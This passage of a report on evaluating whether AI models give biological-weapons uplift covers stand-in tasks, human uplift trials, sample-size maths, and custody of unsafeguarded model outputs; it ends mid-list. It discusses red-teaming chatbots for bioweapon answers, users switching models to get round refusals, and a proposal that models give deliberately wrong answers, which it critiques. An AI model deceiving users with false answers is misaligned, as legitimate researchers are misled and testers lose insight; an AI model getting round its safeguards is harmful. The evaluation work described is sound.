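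One reply is that the relevant skill is often specific to a technique, not an organism. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, includes sample wording for a hypothetical developer in this position. In the example, specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for novices, and the developer uses a virology troubleshooting benchmark that leaves out pathogens used as weapons. The developer adds, "but we think it is still informative." That is reasonable if technique is the barrier, but the sample gives no data showing that it is. The reply is weaker where the barrier is specific to one organism.

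A second, practical reply is that naming a notorious pathogen tends to trigger refusals and filters, which hide what the model can do. In RAND's EVEscape task, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 declined every attempt that involved a protein from a virus on the US select agent list. Testers can avoid this by using a model without safeguards, but this produces more hazardous output.

Ackerman and colleagues limit information hazards in their Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark by leaving out an answer key. Its 1,010 open-ended prompts name real weapons agents, but anyone who steals them gets no verified answers, and developers have none to train a model on. However, in the team's pilot test, 15 experts rated a model's answers for accuracy and completeness, so much of the hazard lies in the results rather than the benchmark.

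In the first paper in the series, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) raise different problems, which affect every kind of stand-in. In their example, a model fails 75% of a benchmark's questions about practical know-how, but the 25% it answers together explain how to complete one dangerous task, so the low score is falsely reassuring. They add that existing benchmarks cover too little about low-skilled attackers, who ask simpler questions, and about planning and secrecy, which involve no biology.

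Testers can derive each prompt from a specific task that an attacker would have to complete, then group the results by task. Designers of harmless stand-ins can do the same. If five questions about harmless organisms test the five skills that one dangerous task requires, the results should be grouped, and a model that passes all five deserves more attention than one that passes five unrelated questions.

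### What would show that a stand-in works

Nobody can check a stand-in task against a real attack, because that would require carrying one out. Ackerman and colleagues note that, as far as they know, no benchmark designer has ever planned or carried out an attack, so even the choice of which skills to test depends on past cases and deduction. At most, testers can compare the stand-in with a more hazardous test that a few trusted people run under strict control. After that, everyone else can use the harmless version.

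The simplest comparison gives many models both tests and calculates the correlation between the scores. This can mislead, because a model that is better at everything will do well on both. The tester should therefore also give the models a test of general ability and calculate the partial correlation, which removes the part that general ability explains. If *r*<sub>SH</sub> is the correlation between the stand-in and the hazardous test, and *r*<sub>SG</sub> and *r*<sub>HG</sub> are their correlations with general ability, the partial correlation is:

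(*r*<sub>SH</sub> − *r*<sub>SG</sub> × *r*<sub>HG</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>SG</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>HG</sub>²))

Suppose the two tests have a correlation of 0.90, and each has a correlation of 0.92 with general ability. The partial correlation between the tests, after controlling for general ability, is only 0.35, so the stand-in adds little to what an ordinary science exam would have predicted.

Matched pairs would answer the objection about weapons agents more directly. The tester asks the same question about a harmless organism and a dangerous one, and changes nothing else. Ackerman and colleagues nearly had such data. Their pilot used two versions of the prompts, one with a preset bacterium in each prompt and one with a bacterium assigned at random from three highly dangerous ones. They then merged the answers and published no results by organism. If they still have the ratings, they could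 separate them by organism without producing any new hazardous text.

Training experiments offer another kind of evidence. If researchers remove the knowledge behind the stand-in task and the model then fails the hazardous test, the two probably depend on some of the same knowledge. The WMDP experiment shows why such a study needs a control. The result would be convincing if scores fell on both tests but stayed the same in ordinary virology.

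For a rule-out test, the most important figure is the number of misses, meaning models that fail the stand-in but pass the hazardous test. A miss could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards, while the opposite error only leads to an unnecessary further test. Finding no misses among a few models is limited evidence that misses are rare. If 20 independent models produced no misses, the true miss rate among models able to pass the hazardous test could still be as high as 14%. That limit assumes all 20 could pass the hazardous test, and it would be higher if fewer could. Many models are also closely related, which makes the effective sample smaller.

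Laboratory work can test whether good written answers lead to successful experiments. ABC-Bench did this with harmless DNA, and trials with novices apply the same idea to people. This evidence can become outdated because a new model may know the stand-in's subject better or worse than the hazardous one. Trusted testers would need to repeat the comparison between the two from time to time.

### A constructed example: replacing one question

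Suppose a developer must decide whether a new model needs an expensive restricted test before release. A biologist on the team proposes asking the model how to rescue failing cultures of a virus on the select agent list. A correct answer would explain how to fix a dangerous process, so the reviewers ask for a stand-in task.

The biologist first identifies the skill the question was meant to measure, which is working out from incomplete records why a virus culture failed and choosing the experiment that would settle the cause. She then writes a new problem about a bacteriophage (a virus that infects only bacteria) of a kind students grow in teaching laboratories. The model receives several weeks of invented laboratory notes in which the yield gradually falls. It has to name the most likely cause, propose one control experiment, and state which result would prove its diagnosis wrong. Because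 the biologist invented the fault and the notes, the model cannot have memorised the answer.

| Part of the original question | In the stand-in | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from incomplete records | Kept | None |
| Choosing a control experiment | Kept | None |
| Facts about the dangerous virus | Lost | Unknown, since the model may know more or less about it |
| Growing animal cells, which the virus needs | Lost, since the phage grows in bacteria | Score may be too high |
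| Amount of public guidance | Greater for the phage | Score may be too high |
| Willingness to help | Lost | The team needs a separate refusal test |

Most of the known errors make the model look more capable than it is, which is acceptable in a test meant to rule out capability. If the model fails a varied set of stand-in problems, the developer can reasonably infer that it would also struggle with the original question. The weakness in the third row of the table remains, because a model could reason poorly about phages and still have memorised a specific remedy for the dangerous virus. If the model passes, the developer still does not know whether it could rescue the dangerous culture, but has a reason to pay for the restricted test.

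The biologist could get a closer match by using a weakened vaccine strain that grows in animal cells. That would restore the fourth row, but some of the model's advice might also work on the strain's dangerous relatives, so the team would have to protect the answers. The reviewers approve the phage version and ask her to keep the table with the scores, so nobody later mistakes a result about phages for one about the select agent.

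## Running trials with human participants

A stand-in task shows what a model can produce, but not what a person would manage to do with it. The person may ask the wrong question, miss the one useful sentence in a long reply, or make a mistake while doing the experiment. Someone else might do just as well by watching a video instead of using the model. Benchmarks don't measure these differences, so testers who want to measure uplift directly need a controlled study.

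Testers randomly assign participants to a group with the model or a group without it, which tends to spread skill and patience evenly between them. Both groups get the same task, the same amount of time and internet access, so a difference in success rates too large to be chance should come from the model. Testers can report the model's effect as the difference between the two rates or as their ratio, and these can give opposite impressions when success is rare. For example, a rise from 1% to 4% is a difference of only three percentage points but a fourfold increase.

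### What participants add to the hazard

If 100 participants spend a week on a hazardous task, all of them may come away knowing more about it, including the control group, who will have searched the internet for the same answers. Capability studies also tend to use models without safeguards, so the half of participants given the model may learn which questions such a model answers well.

Laboratory work adds the risk of spills, infections and someone taking a sample home. Many uplift studies need novices, who are more likely than trained staff to have an accident. The ethics board and the biosafety committee both have a role here.

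The team has to vet participants to confirm that supposed novices lack experience and to decide whom it can trust with the material. A background check may exclude people who resemble attackers, but this affects the results little because the study measures skill, not motive. The strictness of the check should depend on what the task could teach. For work that any biology student does, proof of identity and safety training may be enough.

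Beyond the usual consent information, participants should know what kind of material they may encounter, what they must keep confidential, and whether the team records their chats and screens. They can leave the study at any time, but they must still keep that information confidential afterwards. A team that recruits its own employees, as Los Alamos did, also has to make sure they feel free to refuse.

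### The first trials

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had twelve teams of three plan a biological attack on paper, working up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models. Experts scored the plans for feasibility and found no significant difference between teams with and without a model.

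RAND selected participants for skills that a group of attackers might have, such as knowledge of biology or experience with language models. It limited the task to planning, so nobody handled an organism. The published report gives scores but not the plans, and identifies the models only as A and B. The models still had their safeguards, and some teams lost time to refusals. Because each plan came from a team, the study compared only four teams per condition, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

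OpenAI's study, *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024), was larger and had stricter security. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. They screened everyone for national security concerns, required non-disclosure agreements and held the sessions in person under supervision. Participants completed five separate written tasks, each about one stage of creating a threat, so nobody had to write a complete plan. OpenAI kept the tasks private on the advice of Gryphon Scientific, the biosecurity consultancy that helped design them.

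Half of the biologists and half of the students could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Only the biologists had a research version that answered hazardous questions without refusing. This was a sensible precaution because they already worked with dangerous material and the students did not, but it means the biologists' larger gain could come from their expertise, the lack of refusals, or both.

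The methods of these two studies have lasted better than their results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises a later trial by Anthropic that also used written plans. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and one group had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

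A marked plan of that kind is about as hazardous as a text can be, but the trial informed a decision. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to the company's choice of stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

### A trial in a working laboratory

All of these participants wrote answers. To test whether a model helps people do hands-on work, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. Hong and colleagues report that the trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-six participants could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

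Five tasks modelled reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants measured out small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a virus and measured a quantity of RNA. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence, and completing all three was the preregistered primary outcome.

The team chose materials that could not make a dangerous virus. The human cells had tested negative for human pathogens, the bacteria were a harmless strain of *E. coli*, and the virus, a type researchers use to carry genes into cells, does not cause disease. The RNA came from an unrelated human gene. Participants also did the tasks separately and never carried one product through from beginning to end. This made the trial safer, but even a participant who passed every task had not shown that they could complete a whole project.

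An independent ethics board, Advarra, approved the protocol and its amendments. Hong and colleagues also thank the members of an institutional biosafety committee, but do not describe its decision in their account of the trial's oversight. A separate advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two funders each had a representative on that board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, so the developers' industry body had a say in whether to publish a study of its members' products.

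Participants gave written consent, and the recruitment material stressed that they could withdraw and still be paid for time already worked. They had to complete safety training for a level 2 laboratory before they began. The published eligibility criteria include no background check, which seems reasonable because universities teach these skills to undergraduates.

The rest of the design helped keep the comparison between the groups valid. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They used the team's laptops and phones, which blocked messaging for everyone and AI tools for the internet group. The models ran without the classifiers that normally stop dangerous requests. Two coordinators who knew the group assignments collected the samples and shuffled them, so the people who measured the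 samples could not tell which group had produced them.

### What the laboratory trial found

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The primary result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

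Results on the individual tasks were more favourable to the model group, which had the higher success rate in four of the five. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. That difference fell just short of the trial's threshold for significance. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. But that analysis excludes people based on what they did after random assignment, so the groups may no longer be comparable.

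People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached the step in question for 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. The second result is less impressive than it sounds because the steps in a task are sequential, so an early lead carries over into the later counts.

After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues added a statistical model that pools all five tasks, so that the results on each inform the estimates for the others. They estimate that access to a language model multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). If the model's assumptions are right, there is an 85.5% chance of at least some benefit and only a small chance that success more than triples. This analysis carries less weight than one planned in advance. In its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular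 biology?*, Active Site claims only "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

### Wrong advice before the bench

Many readers took the result as evidence for tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only through practice. On this view, a model can explain a procedure, but a novice lacks the manual skill to carry it out. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans challenged this view in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks.

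They concentrated on the DNA assembly task. Its first step needs no manual skill: participants had to work out which of 17 DNA fragments would form the two required products, and by what method. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who ordered materials ordered the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 went on to succeed, so almost four out of five seemed to have failed at the bench work.

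But many of the 56 had ordered several fragments, only some of them correct. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven of the 60 had used a wrong combination and four more had used a wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. Twelve of those 29 did, a success rate of 41%, about twice the rate that the original count implied. Of the 48 people who failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked.

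The notebooks show which fragments people used, and the chats show how often the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, had already said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

The 41% figure probably overestimates novices' manual skill. Participants who got the planning right may also have been more careful workers, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed at the bench anyway. The figure also covers only the model group, so it doesn't show how much uplift better advice would have produced.

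Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded prompts better. They suggest that a new trial could find greater uplift. That is plausible, and it is a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as reassurance about current models. But their suggestion uses what models write to predict how people will perform, and the trial showed how unreliable such predictions can be.

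The analysis was possible only because Active Site had kept the chats and notebooks. Since the materials were harmless, keeping them carried little risk. A team that plans to share such records with other organisations should say so in the consent form, because participants may write things to a chatbot that they would not expect a stranger to read.

### A trial on computers

Zhang and colleagues, a team led from the data company Scale AI, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and ABC-Bench. The study involved no laboratory work, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest set. Those with access to models could switch between several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

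The trial had two parts. In the first, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Comparing each person with themselves removes the effect of differences in ability between people. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned each of the other 47 participants, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, to one condition for a long computer task.

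To keep AI use out of the control condition, the researchers had participants avoid AI summaries in search results, and their platform logged every use of a model. They could not rule out use elsewhere, but most participants in the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for a high score. A few participants found some of the published test questions online, and the researchers stopped using one of the affected question sets early.

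Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts who had only the internet attempted four of the eight sets, and novices with models beat them on three of those. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28% and experts scored 22%, according to the Hindustan Times article. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice, so participants sometimes rejected or failed to obtain a correct answer.

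Only ten people answered the written questions, which is a small sample for a claim about novices in general. Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, so they were not typical users of AI, even though they were novices in biology.

Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards. This figure measures participants' perceptions, not how often the models refused. Participants were answering technical questions rather than asking openly for help with a weapon, and if one model refused, they could try another. A real attacker could also switch models, which a refusal benchmark that tests one model at a time does not account for.

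Scale AI suggests that plausible but incorrect answers might deter misuse better than refusals, which users can easily recognise and work around. The laboratory trial shows how effective wrong answers can be at derailing a novice. But if a model mistook a legitimate researcher or doctor for an attacker, it would give them the same false answer, with no refusal to warn them. Testers would also no longer be able to tell whether a model lacks the knowledge or is concealing it.

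Scale AI says it limited the study's risk by keeping it on computers, using no biological materials and keeping the test questions confidential. The first two measures prevent accidents but don't limit what participants learn, so researchers running this kind of trial have to limit that risk mainly through their choice of questions and participants.

### Why the two trials disagree

The age of the models cannot explain the difference, because both trials used models from mid-2025. Safeguards cannot explain it either, because the classifiers were turned off only in the laboratory trial, which found less uplift.

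| | Laboratory trial | Computer trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates | 57, from science and other backgrounds |
| Preparation for using AI | A four-hour course | Some had tested models or written prompts before |
| Work | Physical tasks over eight weeks | Written questions and computer tasks of up to 13 hours |
| What counted as success | A sample or result that passed measurement | A correct answer |
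| Main result | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without | 4.16 times as accurate with models |

The difficulty of laboratory work is not a sufficient explanation by itself. Suppose a model raises the chance of a correct plan from 20% to 80%, and one in ten people with a correct plan then succeeds at the bench. Overall success rises from 2% to 8%. The bench work reduces the gain from 60 percentage points to six, but success is still four times as likely. A trial with 76 people per group would miss a gain that small more often than not, which may partly explain the result. However, the pooled estimate makes a fourfold effect on a typical laboratory task unlikely, so participants must have lost some of the advantage before or during the work.

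Some of the model's benchmark performance was probably lost because novices had to describe their problems themselves. A benchmark question is a well-formed problem, with the relevant facts supplied by an expert. A novice whose cells are dying has to notice that something is wrong, decide what matters and describe it, and the model can only work from that description. Participants in the computer trial could give the model a problem that somebody else had already put into words.

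Wrong advice also sets participants back more in a laboratory than on a written test, where a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next. One wrong fragment can waste days of otherwise competent work. The comparison groups also had different amounts of room to improve. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so no model could have doubled that rate, but the written questions were hard enough that novices could still improve a lot.

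A developer deciding how to treat a model can use both results. The computer trial is better evidence about planning, and the laboratory trial is better evidence about execution. Neither trial tested experienced biologists at the bench, who would be better able to spot wrong answers and could therefore gain more from the right ones.

### How many people a trial needs

Active Site planned for about 75 people per group because its pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence. Outside forecasters expected 12% and 27%. Far fewer participants succeeded than either had predicted, so the trial had little statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues estimated the power at about 36% for a doubling of the odds of success.

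The number of people required in each group is approximately:

*n* = (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The value of *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, and *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.84 for 80% power. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868] / 0.066² ≈ 317

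A trial would therefore need roughly 320 people per group, or 640 in all, more than four times as many as Active Site recruited. A one-sided test, which can detect only improvement, would need about 250 per group. Hong and colleagues finally used an exact test, which suits small counts better but needs somewhat more people than the formula gives.

Detecting larger effects takes far fewer participants. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents judged that a future finding of fivefold uplift would correspond to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. By the same formula, a trial could detect a fivefold rise from 6.6% with about 32 people per group. Active Site's trial was large enough to detect a fivefold rise and did not find one, but it was too small to provide much evidence about a twofold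 rise.

Before recruiting anyone, a team should work out the smallest uplift that would change its decision. If only a very large uplift would, several hundred extra participants add expense and teach more people the skills without helping the team decide. If a doubling would matter, the team can make the task easier, so that more people in both groups finish, or record progress through the steps as well as final success. These alternatives to a larger trial are more attractive when the task is hazardous, because fewer people practise it.

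Time is a bigger obstacle than money, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. One of its researchers helped lead the trial, which cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for the benchmark LAB-Bench. But the trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it ran, so a trial like this cannot fit into the short time before a model's release.

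METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from any release, to check whether the quicker benchmarks still predict what people can do. If a trial showed more uplift than expected, the developer could then tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. METR acknowledges that this would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

### The planned level 2 study

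In September 2026, developers were reported to be planning a study with many participants at biosafety level 2. The study was probably the Active Site trial, which had finished a year earlier. The Frontier Model Forum's undated post *Latest from the FMF* announces a large study of that kind as upcoming. The post must date from 2025, because it describes the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, as completed "earlier this year".

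The details of the announced study also match the trial by Hong and colleagues. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, were to pay for a study of novices in a level 2 laboratory, with an internet-only control group and an advisory board to review the results before publication. The trial had all of these features, and both organisations helped fund it. As of December 2026 there is no public sign of a second study, so nobody should count the announcement as further evidence or delay a decision to wait for new results from it.

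A successor study would be valuable because the models have changed so much, but it could not test tasks much closer to the real danger. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, told the Financial Times that a study showing that AI can help someone build an influenza virus is often neither possible nor advisable because the biosafety risks are too great (reprinted in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*).

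METR would like the next trials to examine whether models help teams of experts with new designs. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and a new design has no established procedure to judge success against. Harmless materials would also offer less protection than they did in Active Site's laboratory, because the experts could produce a hazardous design before any laboratory work began.

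## Keeping unsafeguarded models, questions and answers secure

Active Site's laboratory trial was safe largely because its materials could not make a dangerous virus. A test of a model's knowledge of dangerous biology lacks that protection because the model's answers are themselves the hazard. The test also can't measure that knowledge if the model refuses to answer. For example, three models refused every sample of ABC-Bench's screening task, so their ability to do it is unknown. To measure it, a developer has to test an unsafeguarded model, a version without refusal training or filters.

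The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers often test a model before adding safeguards. Both refusal training and provider-side filters have to be absent, because a model with only the filter switched off may still refuse requests that the filter used to block. With both absent, the score measures what someone could obtain by stealing the model or defeating every safeguard, which may be far more than the public can get from the finished product.

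Testing unsafeguarded models is the most restricted form of testing because someone could steal either the stored answers or access to the model itself. Stolen answers would cover only what the testers asked, but a thief with a password to the model could ask it anything until someone closed the account.

### Who tests these models

| Tester | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Any version of the model | Works for the company whose product it judges |
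| Contracted expert | Whatever the contract allows | Usually cannot speak freely about the results |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models before release, by voluntary agreement | Cannot compel access or changes |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Often models with safeguards reduced or removed | Also depends on agreements with developers |
| Independent academic | Usually the public product | Cannot test a closed model without its safeguards |

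Developers often hire specialist evaluators such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio, and they also hire individual scientists for red-team exercises. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, described one such exercise in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). A company had hired him to probe a chatbot before its release, and he said it answered "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Reviewers therefore cannot fully predict the worst answer from a list of planned questions. The company added some safeguards afterwards, but Relman thought them insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the product.

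The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its red team tries to get forbidden answers out of models and reports the weaknesses it finds to the companies, which try to fix them. AISI has no regulatory power and receives no information about how developers train the leading models. It publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain government agencies and companies.

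The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) replaced the U.S. AI Safety Institute. NIST's May 2026 statement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Evaluators from across government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. The statement does not mention what clearances evaluators need or how long they keep a model's answers.

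AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to bring national security information into a test. An analyst who has studied a past weapons programme might recognise that an ordinary-looking answer removes a difficulty that held the programme back. But the analyst's explanation may be classified, so the developer could learn that its model has a problem without learning enough to correct it.

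Government testers can also lose access to models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed reports in September 2026 that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared, but AISI's director confirmed that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that the British AI minister announced in October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Having fewer testers reduces the number of copies of hazardous answers but leaves fewer people who can notice a mistake.

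Independent academics have the least access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that some major companies give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. The study, written for the British defence think tank RUSI and funded by Google, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It leaves out government testers and openly downloadable models. Signatories to the EU code of practice promise external evaluators access to models without safeguards "where appropriate", but the code does not define what access is appropriate. Academics can run openly downloadable models without permission. With a closed model, they can measure refusals but cannot check a developer's claim about what the model can do without safeguards.

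### The April 2026 transcripts

Relman was one of several experts who spoke to The New York Times for its April article. Some of them gave the newspaper transcripts of more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots, including publicly available ones, had discussed biological weapons. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, supplied several and withheld others he considered too dangerous to share. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, some of whom thought parts of the answers were realistic or could help a skilled biologist.

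The companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its own biologists had judged the information in its chats, which came from an earlier model, to be publicly available. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished plausible-sounding text from what a person would need to act.

Google's reply does not resolve the concern, because a compilation of public facts can still be hazardous. Sanderford's distinction is stronger, because the transcripts come from experts who knew what to ask and could judge the answers. The transcripts also cannot measure uplift without a comparison group.

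Esvelt and other scientists worried that news coverage could guide attackers, but they hoped that public scrutiny would make companies improve their products. Esvelt also argued that companies cannot fix a problem unless an expert warns them. That argument supports telling the company more strongly than it supports telling the public.

There was a case for publicity, since Relman had already reported his findings privately and considered the response inadequate, and anyone with an account could discover that a public chatbot answered such questions. But the article gave more detail than readers needed. It left out the name of Relman's pathogen but described the ideas behind several other answers, and each description creates an attention hazard. Readers could have understood the weakness in the safeguards from the category of request and the experts' verdicts.

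The transcripts had also passed from scientists to journalists to seven more experts, and every recipient had to store them somewhere. Testers need to control where the answers go before they publish anything about a restricted test. The next section covers what to publish.

### Following an answer through custody

Suppose a developer lets an outside team ask an unsafeguarded model 200 questions over two weeks. The questions fall into five groups, one for each stage of a dangerous process.

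The team first sets aside a few machines for the test, with no email, cloud storage or removable drives. A closed model normally stays on the developer's servers, so the machines need one connection to it and should have no other. Hurel and colleagues recommend "no-export environments", which let evaluators work with sensitive material without taking it away. They also want evaluators to pass a security assessment before getting access, and staff to be screened. Each person should have a separate login, protected by a physical security key, that expires automatically when the two weeks end, so that forgotten accounts don't stay open.

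Trusting the recipients is not enough to keep a model secure. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

The system should record who opened each answer, when, and from which machine. Hurel and colleagues also recommend recording and reviewing whole sessions, but a recording that contains the answers needs the same protection as the answers. The team can therefore keep a separate access log that contains no technical text and give it to a security officer outside the team. The officer can look for graders who open answers assigned to someone else or download many at once.

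If two experts each grade all 200 answers, only two people see the hazardous material, but both see the whole process. Assigning two different graders to each of the five stages exposes ten people to some of it, but limits what one careless or dishonest grader can reveal, because each sees at most 40 answers. However, graders who see only one stage cannot tell whether the model's advice fits together across stages. If the decision depends on that, one trusted reviewer should read answers from all the stages, but only those the graders have already marked as correct.

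Hurel and colleagues call for rules on how evaluators store, transmit and retain a model's answers, and for contracts that require them to destroy data. They set no retention periods. In this example, a reasonable schedule would be:

| Material | When to delete it |
|---|---|
| Full answers and session recordings | Seven days after a second grader has checked the marks |
| Graders' corrections and comments | At the same time as the answers |
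| Questions | When the developer no longer needs to repeat the test |
| Scores, access log and record of deletion | After several years |

The schedule has to cover backups and the developer's copies too. If the developer must preserve some answers to reproduce the test or settle a dispute about its result, it can keep one encrypted copy that nobody can open unless two named people agree. Where the law requires a developer to keep the unredacted version of a published report, the report should summarise hazardous answers by category from the first draft, so that the unredacted version contains no protocol.

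The last part of custody is a way to report urgent findings. Hurel and colleagues propose a contract that requires evaluators to tell the developer about a dual-use capability within a fixed number of hours. The evaluator could telephone a named person, give the category and seriousness of the finding, and leave the transcript in the test environment for the developer to inspect. Relman's experience suggests adding a second contact, such as a government institute, that the evaluator may tell if the developer does too little. Without that permission in the contract, a dissatisfied evaluator has to either stay silent or go to the press.

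Hurel and colleagues rate question-and-answer access and evaluation results as the least risky things to share overall, and permission to alter a model's internal workings as the most risky. Their ratings are indicative, and many of the risks they consider concern the theft or alteration of a company's technology. The ranking is a poor guide to this kind of biology test because someone who can only type questions into an unsafeguarded model may learn far more about causing harm than someone who can inspect the internals of a safer one. Grading by experts also makes the results more hazardous to share.

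### Storing answer keys as hashes

One way to protect an answer key is to store only a hash of each answer. A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, but nobody can practically work backwards from the number to the text.

In a toy version, the software numbers the letters from *a* = 1 to *z* = 26, multiplies each letter's number by its position in the word, adds the results, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. If the correct answer is "wren", the sum is 23 × 1 + 18 × 2 + 5 × 3 + 14 × 4 = 130, and the remainder is 29. The answer file contains only 29. If the model answers "robin", the same calculation gives 59, so the software can mark it wrong without storing the right answer.

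Many words share the number 29 in this toy version. A real function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, so two different answers will almost never share one. It also gives unrelated numbers for "wren" and "a wren", so the method suits short answers in a fixed format and cannot mark an explanation.

Guessing is a more serious weakness. A thief who suspects that the answer is a bird can hash bird names until one matches. With a four-option question, the thief needs at most four attempts. A deliberately slow hash function helps only a little, because at one second per guess the thief can try 10,000 possible answers in less than three hours.

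Joining several answers before hashing them does not protect them from a thief whose own model gets nearly all of them right. Forty four-option questions have 4⁴⁰ possible sets of answers, about 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is too many to search. But if the thief's model gets 36 of the 40 right, the thief can start from that model's answers and change up to four of them. That leaves fewer than eight million sets to try, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. The tester also loses information, because the combined hash shows only whether the tested model got all 40 right.

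Publishing hashes of hazardous answers can help an attacker, who can use them to check which of a model's answers are correct. The test owner should instead mix a secret key into each hash and keep that key on a separate server. Evaluators send answers to the server, which returns a score and limits the number of attempts. A thief who takes the answer file but not the secret key can't use the file to check guesses. The questions and the model's answers still need protection, because hashing protects only the answer key.

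### Testing inside a secure enclave

Sometimes a tester wants to keep its questions from the developer, who does not want to hand over the model. Hurel and colleagues recommend secure enclaves for giving outsiders access to a model's weights. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator should be unable to read.

Imagine that the developer's secret "model" is the rule "double the number and add one". The tester's secret questions are 3, 5 and 10, and the answer key contains 7, 11 and, by mistake, 20. The test has five steps:

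1. Both sides inspect the grading program and agree that it will release only a total score.
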